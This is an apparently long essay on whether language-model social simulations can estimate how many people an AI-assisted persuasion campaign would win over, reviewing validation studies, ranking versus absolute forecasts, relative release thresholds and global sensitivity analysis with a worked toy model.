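Choosing a simulator for its realism can even make its estimates of effects worse. When Li and Ji gave the models example answers from similar people, the predicted answers improved, but the errors in the effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. The models also exaggerated the link between belief and behaviour. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 among real participants and at least 0.39 among simulated ones. A simulator with this fault would overstate how much changing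 people's beliefs changes their behaviour. All three models were small and fairly old, and newer ones may do better. Still, Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, found a similar pattern in a different survey experiment, where several effects were in the right direction but not consistently the right size. Even the detailed interviews in Park and colleagues' study removed only about half of the exaggeration in experimental effects.

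None of these simulated people talk to each other, which is why Larooij and Törnberg left an earlier version of Park and colleagues' work out of their review. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) prove with a small example that interaction can make a simulation inaccurate even if every agent is accurate on its own. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose 0 or 1 at random and then choose again. Ann always repeats her choice. If Ben cannot see it, he repeats his own, and the two match half the time. If he can see it, a real person in his position copies Ann, so the pair always match, but a simulated Ben chooses the opposite, so they never do. In both cases, each person picks 1 half the time in every round. A researcher who compared individuals one by one would therefore find that the simulation agreed perfectly with real people, even though letting Ben see Ann's choice makes real pairs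 match more often and simulated pairs stop matching.

Zheng and colleagues then tested eight recent models on 30 classic social experiments. They scored each model by the share of runs in which an effect had the same direction as in the human study, minus the share in which it was reversed. When the best model predicted the direction from a description of the experiment, it scored 0.847. When the same model played the participants, it scored 0.453, with 66% of effects in the right direction and 21% reversed. Neither telling the agents what the model had predicted nor adding more agents significantly improved the result.

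Scores were worse when there were more steps between the intervention and the outcome. They were lowest for the seven experiments on networks, communication and collective intelligence, which are the ones most like the spread of a message. The eight models averaged 0.011 on these, meaning that the simulated effects were reversed almost as often as they were right. An estimate of spread also has to get the size of an effect right, which the scores do not measure.

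Researchers are starting to test simulators on outcomes the language model has not seen. In Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), *SOCIOVERSE2*, simulated households and firms estimate national indices of consumer confidence and business activity for dates after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model cannot have memorised the answers, which addresses one of Larooij and Törnberg's concerns. Modellers can check many of these estimates because official indices are published regularly, but there is no comparable series for the number of people AI has manipulated.

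### Why "what if this model were released?" has no direct test

A release decision depends on comparing the future with the model to the future without it, but only one of them will happen. A simulator can run both. *From Plausible to Causal* (Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of simulation's main advantages, because the researcher controls the intervention and can keep everything else the same. In the paper's imaginary simulation of 1,000 online discussions, 30% end in severe harassment without an automated reply to the first uncivil message, and 8% do with the reply. If the reply never makes a discussion worse, there is a 73% chance (1 − 0.08/0.30) that it would have prevented severe harassment in a discussion that ended that way without it.

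The 73% applies to the simulated community. Goyal and colleagues call such figures "simulator-conditional causal estimates" and propose that, for use in real decisions, the simulated rates with and without the intervention should both be close to the real ones. When the intervention is the release of an AI model, researchers can observe at most one of the two real rates.

In the worked example's toy model, AI accounted for 62,500 of the 100,000 people won over. Suppose another simulator also gives 100,000 with AI but 90,000 without it, so AI accounts for only 10,000. If the developer releases the AI model and a survey finds that about 100,000 people were won over, both simulators will have been correct about the total, and the survey will not show which is right about AI's contribution. If the developer withholds the AI model, nobody will be able to check even the total with AI.

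The best reply is that other sciences face the same problem and manage it. A doctor never sees how a treated patient would have fared without the drug, but a randomised trial can estimate the drug's average effect by comparing similar groups. Researchers could test simulators on interventions whose effects they already know from experiments, or from natural experiments, in which some event changes conditions for one group but not for a comparable one. Goyal and colleagues suggest starting with measures that online communities have already taken, such as bans, quarantines and explanations for removed posts. If a simulator repeatedly predicted the effects of such measures correctly, it would be reasonable to give some weight to its estimate for a similar but untried measure.

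Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) ran a check of this kind in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*. They used OASIS, the software that also provides IO Factory's platform. They gave 13,835 agents feeds of real Twitter posts and added two or four news posts to each feed of 40. They compared the results with those of a field experiment on YouTube that had increased the amount of news recommended to real users.

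| | Rise in news as a share of the feed (percentage points) | Rise in news as a share of engagement or viewing (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, two posts added | 4.93 | 6.55 | 1.33 |
| Simulation, four posts added | 9.86 | 10.98 | 1.11 |
| YouTube experiment | 11.99 | 16.29 | 1.36 |

The ratios are close, which is encouraging, especially because the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and old model. But the test was loose. The simulation counted likes, comments, reposts and follows on Twitter, while the experiment recorded what people watched on YouTube. The agents' feeds came from a fixed pool of posts, so the test did not cover agents influencing each other. The human result was also available in advance. Li and colleagues suggest that publishing the simulation's predictions before running the human experiment would be a stronger test.

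Their study also shows why a simulation that succeeds with one intervention may not succeed with another. Moving news to the top of the feed had by far the largest simulated effect, more than four times that of adding four posts. But there was no comparable human study to check it against, and Li and colleagues suspect that the effect is partly so large because of how the language model reads the feed. People scroll through a feed, whereas the model receives all 40 posts at once and tends to favour the first few. In the unmodified feeds, 70% of the agents' engagement went to the top three posts.

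For manipulation, the closest test would be a randomised study that sent people a harmless persuasive message and followed both them and their friends. This would measure onward spread, and researchers could ask several simulation teams to predict it beforehand. A staggered release could also provide a natural experiment. If a company released a model in some countries months before others, researchers could measure how differently opinion changed in the two groups and compare that with a simulator's earlier prediction. The comparison would be imperfect, because posts cross borders and companies have reasons for choosing one country over another. It would also cover only models that the company had already judged safe enough to release, whereas a threshold is meant for more persuasive ones.

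## Absolute forecasts and rankings of scenarios

A developer who cannot check a simulation's estimate of how many people a campaign would win over might still use the simulation to support a weaker claim. The strongest claim is an absolute forecast, such as 100,000 people won over. It is weaker to claim that campaign A would win over more people than campaign B, and weaker still to claim only that an outcome is possible, for example that one manipulative account can swing an election in a small town.

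Absolute forecasts, rankings and claims that an outcome is possible need different evidence. Before trusting a forecast figure, a decision-maker needs a record of predictions that came close enough to real outcomes for the decision at hand. They can trust a ranking if past predictions usually put the worse scenario first, even if the figures were far off. A single run can show that an outcome is possible, provided the simulation's rules are realistic.

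### A model built for one purpose

Social scientists who build simulations distinguish seven purposes for a model: prediction, explanation, description, exploring a theory, illustrating an idea, suggesting an analogy, and helping a group reach a shared understanding. A model that serves one purpose well needs a separate justification for any other. For example, an explanatory model has to reproduce something that has already happened, and its builders usually adjust it until it does. In doing so, they may fit the model to accidents of that one case, which can make its forecasts unreliable even if it explains the case well.

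The 1972 book *The Limits to Growth* used a computer model of population, industry and natural resources to illustrate how delayed feedback could end in collapse. The book warned that its graphs were not exact predictions, but many readers mistook them for forecasts, and critics attacked them as such.

The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, from about the same time, supports a claim about what is possible. Households in the model move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even if households are content with 30% of neighbours from their own group, the neighbourhoods become sharply segregated. The model shows that mild preferences can be enough to cause segregation, but not that they did so in any particular city. The simulated election in Storhampton supports a similar claim at best, and its rules are harder to assess because they are hidden inside a language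 model.

A simulation in which nothing bad happens is much weaker evidence. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, point out that developers train language models to be helpful and harmless, so simulated people may refuse to behave aggressively even where real people would. A researcher could then miss catastrophic but plausible outcomes. Taillandier and colleagues consider language-model agents useful for interactive simulations and educational games, but are more doubtful about using them to explain or predict.

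*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes limits on what researchers claim from these simulations. It distinguishes claims about an individual agent's decisions, qualitative patterns in a group, and precise quantities in a group, such as a spread estimate. When agents vary less than real people do, the paper recommends claiming only qualitative patterns, and even these become doubtful if the agents' average behaviour is also wrong. Of the 21 studies it reviewed, nine had examined variation, and most of those found less than among people. Only three of the 21 made quantitative claims about a group.

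Variation among people matters because a few unusual people can determine whether something spreads. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold models show how. Suppose each of 100 people will join a protest once enough others have joined, and the numbers they require are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person joins unprompted, which is enough for the second, and eventually all 100 take part. If the second person required two others instead of one, the protest would stop at one person, although the average requirement would hardly have changed. If all 100 people had the average requirement, nobody would join.

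Wu and colleagues suggest asking whether a research question would still have an answer if every agent were the average person. A question about which way average opinion moves usually would, but a question about a tipping point would not, and they doubt current language-model simulations are suitable for the latter. A comparison of two campaigns could fall into either group, depending on whether one of them is close to a tipping point.

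### Why an order can survive a wrong number

Suppose a simulator estimates that campaign A would win over 100,000 people and campaign B 60,000. If it overestimates every campaign by 30,000, the true figures are 70,000 and 30,000. If it triples every figure, the true figures are about 33,000 and 20,000. Either error would make the forecasts badly wrong, but the simulator would still be right that A is worse than B. If it overestimated only A, by 50,000, the true order would be reversed.

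It therefore matters which errors the scenarios share. In the estimates by Chen and colleagues, the experts disagreed so widely about the discount for inattentive viewers that the figure for video advertising ranged from 21,000 to 1.26 million votes. That uncertainty would not affect a comparison of two video campaigns, because the same discount applies to both. But it does affect a comparison with the chatbot campaign, which they put at 57,000 votes without a discount. The chatbot campaign wins more votes than the video campaign if the discount for video is 1%, and far fewer if it is the median expert's 14%.

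Epidemiologists have compared rankings across many models. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023), 16 research groups used 17 models to compare four policies for an American county of 100,000 people during the COVID-19 pandemic. The county could keep non-essential workplaces closed for six months, reopen them when cases fell below 5% of their peak, reopen them two weeks after the peak, or reopen them immediately. Estimates of infections varied widely between models, but the rankings of the policies were generally similar, and immediate reopening ranked worst in every model. Combining the models gave a median of 48,100 infections for immediate reopening and 8,527 for continued closure.

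Shea and colleagues had not expected so much agreement, but the four policies are largely degrees of the same measure. Any model in which contact at work spreads the virus would tend to rank them in that order. Agreement also doesn't show that the models are right, since they may share a mistake. Shea and colleagues compared their projections with deaths in 84 similar counties that had stayed closed, where the median was 48, against a projected 73. This checked the number for only one policy, so it didn't test the order of the four.

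In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 play 1,271 people who had taken part in a Baltimore-area survey, and registered its predictions for 22 new questions before the next survey began. They compared how the predicted and actual average answers ranked the questions, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match exactly and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.71, although some of the predicted averages were well off. For instance, the simulation predicted that 64% of residents would have opened a window in the past 24 hours, when only 37.5% had.

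Other rankings failed. When Bafna and colleagues ranked the questions by how much people's answers varied, the simulated and real rankings correlated at only 0.31. Two random halves of the real respondents correlated at 0.92, so the error came from the simulation. When the questions were ranked by the gap between conservatives and liberals, the correlation was 0.08, but even the two halves of the real sample correlated at only 0.35. The two groups differed too little on these questions to produce a stable ranking.

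For manipulation, scenarios need to be ranked by their effects, and the evidence that simulations can do this is mixed. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, discuss two large collections of experiments in which simulated and real effect sizes correlated at roughly 0.5 and 0.85, although the simulations overestimated the effects. Some researchers therefore propose using simulations only to find the strongest intervention. Hullman and colleagues warn that such rankings are less precise than they appear, and that simulations are more likely to get the direction of an effect wrong when the real effect is small. A simulator might therefore distinguish a strong campaign from a weak one but fail to rank two of similar strength. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites a less encouraging result from the news site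 Upworthy, where offline estimates of the effects of 183 changes tracked the real effects only weakly.

Simulations may rank interventions less reliably by their effects on behaviour than by their effects on belief. Li and Ji rewrote some of the messages in their climate study to remove or reverse their persuasive force. The simulated effects on attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but the effects on behaviour followed no consistent pattern. Li and Ji recommend using simulated rankings to choose which interventions to test on people. Goyal and colleagues think exact agreement with real effects may be unrealistic, and want researchers to record which interventions their simulators rank in the wrong order.

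### Using the same random draws

Chance adds another error, because each run of a simulation gives a somewhat different total. Let X and Y be the totals in two scenarios and Z the difference between them. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, start from the standard formula for the variance of Z, which measures how widely the difference varies from run to run:

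var(Z) = var(X) + var(Y) − 2 cov(X, Y)

The last term contains the covariance, which is positive if Y tends to be high when X is high. With separate random draws, the covariance is zero and the noise in the two scenarios adds up. If both scenarios use the same draws, a person who is receptive in one is also receptive in the other, and much of the noise cancels.

Suppose the true difference between two scenarios is 11,000 people and each total has a standard deviation of 10,000. With separate random draws, the difference has a standard deviation of about 14,100, and a single pair of runs puts the scenarios in the wrong order about one time in five (assuming a normal distribution). If shared draws produce a correlation of 0.9 between the totals, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 4,500, and a pair of runs gives the wrong order less than 1% of the time. The modeller then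 needs only a tenth as many runs for the same precision.

Starting both runs from the same random seed, the number that determines the sequence of draws, keeps their draws matched only briefly. Most programs take their random numbers from a single sequence. If one more person in scenario A hears the message and must decide whether to accept it, that decision uses up a number, and every later decision in A gets a different number from its counterpart in B. Klein and colleagues solved this problem by matching the draws separately for each decision, agent and time step. Without this matching, even a purely beneficial vaccine can appear to increase disease. In some of their disease models, matching also cut the number of runs needed more than tenfold.

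Language models also choose their words partly at random. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) finds that using the same random draws for two models can reduce the number of samples needed to compare them on benchmarks. In pairwise comparisons, the ranking can depend on whether the models share random draws, so researchers should report whether they did.

Removing noise makes a ranking more stable, but a stable ranking can still be wrong. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) added one-sentence rules of behaviour to simulated people and compared each version with a matched baseline. They tested five rules in a game about contributing to a common good, using 268 configurations of language models and wordings. In repeated samples of at least eight configurations, the same rule always came first.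 But different wordings of a rule about disliking inequality could move contributions in opposite directions. A modeller who tried only one wording could therefore have obtained a stable ranking that another wording would overturn. Liu and colleagues stress that such simulations do not replace tests against human data.

### Two rankings in the worked example

The toy model shows which rankings depend on unknown quantities. A developer might have to choose between three safeguards against the original campaign, in which E is a million, p is 2% and m is 40. The first makes the message 20% less persuasive (p), the second reduces onward exposure by 20% (m), and the third halves the campaign's direct audience (E).

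| Safeguard | People won over if m = 40 (R = 0.8) | People won over if m = 35 (R = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 66,700 |
| Cut m by 20% | 55,600 | 45,500 |
| Halve E | 50,000 | 33,300 |
| Cut p by 20% | 44,400 | 36,400 |

Cutting p by a given percentage always leaves fewer people won over than cutting m by the same percentage. A 20% cut in p leaves 0.8Ep/(1 − 0.8R) people won over, a fifth fewer than the Ep/(1 − 0.8R) left by a 20% cut in m. Both cuts slow onward spread equally, but the cut in p also reduces the number won over directly. The developer can know that cutting p is more effective without measuring E, p or m.

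The comparison with halving E is different. Cutting p by 20% is better when

0.8Ep/(1 − 0.8R) < 0.5Ep/(1 − R)

Ep cancels, and the inequality simplifies to R > 0.75. If p is 2%, m must be above 37.5. At an m of 40, the developer should make the message less persuasive, and at 35 it should halve the audience. An error in E would not change this ranking, since it would multiply every figure in the table by the same factor. But nobody has measured m for AI persuasion, and the real sharing campaigns described by Watts and colleagues had values of R on both sides of 0.75, with the gun control petition below it and the hurricane appeal just above. The developer could vary all the uncertain inputs together to see how often the ranking changes, or choose the safeguard it would regret least if R turned out differently.

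Even the ranking of p above m depends on the structure of the model. The toy model uses one value of p for every conversation, but a safeguard on an AI system might make the AI less persuasive without changing how persuasive people are when they repeat its argument to friends. A 20% cut would then apply only to the first round and leave 80,000 people persuaded, compared with 55,600 after the cut in m. Cutting the AI's persuasiveness would be better only when R is below about 0.56, whereas cutting p in the toy model was better at every value of R.

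### Whether a threshold can be relative

A regulator can't set a risk threshold from a ranking alone, even a perfectly reliable one, because a ranking doesn't include a cut-off. If ten models are ranked by the harm they would do, one of them is the worst whether all ten are harmless or all ten are dangerous. In the COVID-19 study by Shea and colleagues, the combined models estimated how likely each policy was to fill the hospital beds in a county with 200 of them. The chance was 11% with continued closure and 34% with reopening two weeks after the peak. An official can use those figures to decide how much extra capacity to prepare, but couldn't decide this from the order of the policies alone.

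A regulator could instead require a new model to be no worse than models already released. A simulation would then only have to rank the models. Comparisons like this may be what simulators do best, because many errors would affect the old and new models equally. Google already makes a similar comparison with rivals' models when deciding whether to release its own.

The rule works best when the two models differ in only one respect. If a new model has a lower p than the old one and the same audience, the toy model ranks it as safer whatever m is. But suppose the old model has a p of 2% and campaigns using it reach 500,000 people, while the new model has a p of 1.6% but is cheaper to use, so campaigns reach a million (the last two rows of the table). The new model then passes if m is 40 and fails if m is 35.

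The old model may itself have been unacceptable. A company was willing to release it, perhaps without estimating its effect on society. A regulator who uses it as the standard assumes that its harm is tolerable, which is the value judgement in premise 4.

The most serious difficulty is that small permitted increases add up. In principle, a "no worse" rule permits no increase, but a test can only show that a new model is not detectably worse. If a test counted people won over, detecting a rise in p from 2% to 2.1% would take more than 300,000 participants per group, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection. Google's test of Gemini 3 Pro had 610 participants in all. Regulators would therefore have to tolerate some increase.

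Suppose the test for each release allows a new model to be 5% more persuasive than the one before. If each one uses the full allowance, the total in the worked example rises from 100,000 people to about 131,000 after one release, 187,000 after two and 313,000 after three. The third model exceeds the limit of 200,000 even though every release passed its test and p has risen by only 16% overall. Because R is approaching 1, each release also adds more people than the last, from about 31,000 for the first to about 126,000 for the third.

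A regulator could prevent this drift by comparing every new model with the same old one. With a tolerance of 5%, p could never exceed 2.1%, and the total for one campaign would stay at or below 131,000. The regulator would need to keep the old model available for testing and repeat the comparison as people's habits changed. It would also need to control the number of campaigns, because the rule applies to each model separately. If five companies each released a model exactly as persuasive as the old one, all five would pass, and if campaigns using them reached different people, the total would be 500,000.

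## How much the answer depends on parameters nobody has measured

To test an AI model against an absolute limit, such as 200,000 people persuaded, a developer needs a simulation whose figures are roughly right. Some of its inputs come from experiments, but others are guesses.

Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, describe a system for grading the numbers that go into a model by how people obtained them. Its scale for evidence runs from direct measurement of a large sample down to "crude speculation". A simplified version gives three grades for the inputs of an influence simulation:

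| Input | Where a value could come from today | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Change of view straight after talking to the AI | Experiments with thousands of people | Measured |
| Share of that change left after a month | Follow-up surveys on a few topics | Weakly measured |
| Attention people pay outside an experiment | Estimates from 12 experts, from 1% to 60% | Weakly measured |
| People the campaign reaches directly (E) | Advertising figures, if the campaign uses advertisements | Weakly measured |
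| Further people whom each convert exposes (m) | The modeller's assumption | Guessed |
| Chance that those people accept the argument second-hand | The modeller's assumption | Guessed |
| Response of opponents, journalists and platforms | The modeller's assumption | Guessed |

Current persuasion experiments concentrate on the first row.

Even p, the best-supported number in the toy model, combines a measured change of view with a weakly measured discount for attention. Before rounding, p is 1.82%, and with that value the campaign would win over about 67,000 people instead of 100,000.

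### Small errors when R is close to 1

Rounding matters so much because p appears twice in the formula A = Ep/(1 − pm), once for the direct audience and once for the later rounds. For small changes,

percentage change in A ≈ percentage change in p × 1/(1 − R)

When R is 0.8, a 1% rise in p increases A by about 5%. The increase would be about 2% if R were 0.5 and about 20% if R were 0.95. A 1% rise in m has a smaller effect because m affects only the later rounds. It increases A by about R/(1 − R) percent, which is 4% when R is 0.8. A 1% rise in E increases A by 1% whatever the value of R.

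Larger errors in m greatly change the results. The table keeps E at a million and p at 2%, and its last column gives the threshold p* for a limit of 200,000 people.

| m | R | People won over (A) | Threshold (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 33,000 | 4.0% |
| 40 | 0.8 | 100,000 | 2.2% |
| 45 | 0.9 | 200,000 | 2.0% |
| 49 | 0.98 | 1,000,000 | 1.9% |
| 80 | 1.6 | No finite answer | 1.2% |

Raising m from 40 to 45 doubles A, and raising it from 40 to 49 multiplies A by ten. To tell 45 from 49, researchers would have to count people's conversations about the campaign to within about 4%.

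The threshold varies much less, falling only from 2.2% to 1.9% as m rises from 40 to 49. A developer who is unsure about m will therefore make a smaller error calculating the threshold than forecasting how many people will be won over.

But an m of 20 and an m of 80 still lead to opposite decisions. If m is 20, an AI model could be twice as persuasive as the one in the example before it reached the limit. If m is 80, even the campaign without AI, with its p of 1.5%, is over the threshold. Its R would be 1.2, so it would keep growing until it ran out of people. None of the sharing campaigns that Watts and colleagues studied had an R above 1, which is some reason to think 80 is too high.

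### Varying all the inputs together

Global sensitivity analysis varies all uncertain inputs together to measure how much each contributes to the variation in the output. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, distinguish it from uncertainty analysis, which measures only how uncertain the output is. A modeller should do both, because knowing which input causes most of the variation matters little if the output hardly varies.

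The modeller starts by giving each input a range, and usually a probability for each value within it. The computer then draws a value for every input at once, runs the model, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results is the uncertainty analysis. Suppose that p is either 1% or 2%, m is either 10 or 40, all four combinations are equally likely, and E is a million:

| | m = 10 | m = 40 |
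|---|---|---|
| p = 1% | 11,111 | 16,667 |
| p = 2% | 25,000 | 100,000 |

Many modellers would instead start from one combination and change one input at a time. From the top left, doubling p adds about 13,900 people and quadrupling m adds about 5,600. Adding those effects together, they would expect about 30,600 people when both inputs are high. The model gives 100,000 for that combination, but they would never run it. If they started from the bottom right and subtracted the drops from lowering each input, they would predict minus 58,000 people for the top left.

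Changing one input at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. With three inputs, the possible values can be pictured as a cube, and changing one at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. The tested points all lie within a sphere that just touches the faces and fills about half of the cube. Saltelli and colleagues calculate that with ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills less than 0.25% of the space, so a one-at-a-time analysis leaves the rest unexplored.

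They also reviewed 280 highly cited papers containing an uncertainty or sensitivity analysis. In 57 of them, or 20%, the researchers had changed one input at a time, which is inadequate for a nonlinear model. Another 125 papers were unclear about the method or the model, and if those count as flawed too, the figure rises to 65%. Changing one input at a time is attractive partly because the results are easy to interpret. Another reason to avoid the global method, which varies all the inputs together, is that it may show the output to be embarrassingly uncertain.

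#### Morris screening

When a model has dozens of inputs, modellers often begin with a cheap way of finding the ones that matter. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, explain the method of Morris, which changes one input at a time but does so from many randomly chosen starting points. Each change gives an elementary effect:

elementary effect of input j = [f(x with input j raised by Δ) − f(x)] / Δ

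For each input, the modeller calculates the average size of these effects, ignoring their signs, and their standard deviation. If the average is close to zero, the modeller can fix the input at any reasonable value. If the standard deviation is large, the effect depends on the starting point, so the input has a nonlinear effect or interacts with other inputs.

In the four-run example, raising p from 1% to 2% adds 13,889 people when m is 10 and 83,333 when m is 40. If each input's whole range counts as one step, p has an average effect of about 48,600 people, with a standard deviation of about 34,700. The average for m is about 40,300, with the same standard deviation. Both inputs therefore matter, and the large standard deviations indicate that neither has a fixed effect.

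#### Sobol indices

The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol devised indices that divide the variance of the output between the inputs. The first-order index of an input Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = V(mean of Y for each value of Xᵢ) / V(Y)

where Y is the output and V is variance. In the example, the mean of the two runs with p at 1% is 13,889, and the mean of the two with p at 2% is 62,500. Each is 24,306 away from the overall mean of 38,194. The square of that distance is about 591 million, and the variance of all four outputs is about 1,298 million, so the first-order index of p is about 46%. The same calculation gives 31% for m. The remaining 23% is their interaction, the part of the variance that comes from p and m being high or low together.

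An input's total index adds every interaction in which it takes part:

Tᵢ = Sᵢ + Σ Sᵢⱼ + Σ Sᵢⱼₖ + …

Here the total indices are 69% for p and 54% for m, which add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction. Modellers use first-order indices to decide which parameter to measure next, and total indices to decide which ones they can safely leave unmeasured.

The 46% is the share of the variance that learning the true value of p would remove on average, but the actual reduction would depend on that value. If p turned out to be 1%, the answer would be either 11,111 or 16,667, so little variance would remain. If p turned out to be 2%, the answer could still be 25,000 or 100,000, and the variance would be slightly larger than before the measurement.

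These formulas assume that the inputs vary independently, which may be wrong for persuasion, since people who find an argument convincing may also repeat it more often. If a high p always came with a high m, the two middle results would never occur, and half of all runs would give 100,000.

The indices also depend on which output the modeller chooses. If m is 20 or 80 and the limit H is 100,000 or 400,000, the four resulting values of the threshold p* range from 1.1% to 4.4%. m alone explains 92% of their variance and H explains less than 5%, although both parameters vary by a factor of four. The threshold would therefore depend mostly on a guess about how much people talk to their friends, and very little on how many persuaded people regulators decide a society should tolerate.

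### What the analysis costs

To estimate first-order and total indices, modellers commonly draw two random tables, each with N rows and a column for each of the k inputs. For every input, they then make another table by copying the first and replacing that input's column with the one from the second. They run the model once for each row of all these tables, so the cost is

N(k + 2) runs

With ten inputs and an N of 1,000, that means 12,000 runs. Precise estimates can require more. Iooss and Lemaître report that estimating the index of one input to within 10% can take around 10,000 runs, although spreading the sample points more evenly sometimes reduces that number by a factor of ten.

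A laptop could evaluate the toy formula 12,000 times in less than a second. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, a run produces 2,500 social media messages, plus regular surveys of the simulated users, and takes 2 to 11 hours on an A100, a data-centre processor. At that speed, 12,000 runs would take one processor 3 to 15 years, or a hundred processors 10 to 55 days. A large AI developer could afford this, but those simulated people run on small language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models and populations would cost more. The modeller must also either repeat each run or treat chance as an additional source of variance.

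The Morris method needs only r(k + 1) runs, where k is the number of inputs and r is the number of starting points, usually between 4 and 10. For ten inputs, that is 44 to 110 runs. Iooss and Lemaître demonstrate it on a simple model of a river and a dyke with eight inputs. After 45 runs, they could fix three inputs and study the other five more closely. A developer could screen a language-model simulation in the same way, and there is little excuse for basing a threshold on one without at least this much screening.

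### Persona format and base model

A language-model simulation also has inputs that don't correspond to anything in society, such as the choice of language model, the wording of the personas, and how much of their past the agents see and in what format. Wu and colleagues recommend testing whether conclusions hold under small changes to these inputs and to the settings that control the model's randomness, but researchers rarely do this.

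Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Ye and colleagues had two copies of a language model play ten rounds, and ran every version of the game 30 times.

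The players received the same strategic persona as a short paragraph, a list of bullet points or a table. Other versions changed the description of the game or the format of the record of earlier rounds. The results table gives the largest difference in cooperation rate, in percentage points, between any two versions.

| Language model | Format of the persona | Description of the game | Format of the record |
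|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 (not significant) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 (not significant) | 13.8 (not significant) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 (not significant) |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when its persona was written as a paragraph and 23.0% when it was written as a list. The slight difference in wording between the two can't fully explain this gap. The list has a separate line telling the player to "stay strategic and competitive", which might put more weight on competition. But a table version of the persona has the same line, and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost as often with the table as with the paragraph.

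Interaction increased most of these swings. When GPT-5.2 played against fixed strategies, such as always cooperating, replacing the paragraph with the list changed its rate of cooperation by an average of 27 points. When it played against a copy of itself, the rate changed by 75 points, because each player responded to the other's altered behaviour. The swing grew for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but shrank for DeepSeek V3.2. A modeller who tests agents one at a time therefore can't assume that the errors will stay the same size, or that they will grow, once the agents interact.

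Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network, which is closer to a social media campaign than a two-player game is. Over 15 rounds, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation could post, repost, reply or stay silent. Each agent's persona was written either as bullet points or as prose. With GPT-5.2, agents chose the same type of action in both formats in 99.7% of cases, but they chose the same person to reply to or repost in only 55.1%. With prose personas, they interacted more with people who disagreed with them. In a simulation of persuasion, a change like this could affect whom each agent tells, and therefore how likely those people are to be persuaded, even if the number of people told stays the same. The experiment can't show how large that effect would be because the agents' opinions were fixed.

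Some findings about which parameters matter change from one study to the next. In May 2026, Ye, Cao and colleagues reported in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that showing GPT-5.2 agents more posts strengthened echo chambers, while making the agents active more often had no significant effect. In their October study, which used different statistical tests, they found the reverse.

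*The Silicon Society Cookbook* comes closer to a global sensitivity analysis because it varies seven design choices at random across 595 runs. The choices are the number of agents, the language model, the network's shape, whether like-minded agents start out connected, whether agents see their own survey answers, the mix of personalities, and whether there is a biased news account. For each outcome, the study reports each choice's first-order index, the share of variance that the choice explains on its own.

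The choice of language model explained 9% of the variance in how far the agents' agreement changed, more than any other choice. Agreement fell in 83% of the runs with one model but in only 36% with another. Whether agents saw their survey answers explained the second-largest share, less than 3%, so most of the variance came from interactions between the choices and from chance. The number of agents explained the most variance in how often agents changed their minds (23%, compared with 20% for the language model), but this is probably an artefact of how the researchers surveyed the agents.

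The biased news account is the closest thing in these simulations to an influence campaign. It held the best-connected position in the network and posted messages favouring one survey answer. It had no detectable effect on how often agents changed their minds or how much they agreed. If a developer used this simulator to estimate a campaign's effect, the result would depend more on the choice of language model than on whether the campaign took place.

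Training can also make a large difference. The Cookbook compared agents running on one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with and without extra training on social media posts. Agents changed their opinions at a rate of 0.210 with the training and 0.057 without it. These rates aren't the same thing as p, but a difference of that size in p would greatly change the toy model's result. The campaign would win over more than 100,000 people if p were 2%, but only about 7,000 if p were 3.7 times smaller. The Cookbook has no human data that could show which version is more realistic, and newer models may behave differently from the small ones it used.

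Ye and colleagues argue in their May paper that stronger claims need stronger testing. If a simulation is used to suggest a hypothesis, the modeller needs to show only that the result does not depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. Simulations used to guide policy, which includes setting risk thresholds, need the most thorough tests. Ye and colleagues also distinguish modelling choices that represent real social conditions from those that do not. A modeller learns where a result applies if it changes when like-minded agents are more closely connected, but learns that it depends on the software if it changes when a paragraph becomes a list.

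### The ranges and the equations

A sensitivity analysis can explore only the ranges the modeller gives it. Suppose a developer in the four-run example decides, without new evidence, that m must be between 30 and 40 instead of 10 and 40. The share of the variance that m explains on its own then falls from 31% to 14%, and the share explained by p rises from 46% to 74%. The developer could then report that most of the uncertainty comes from p, which laboratories are best equipped to study.

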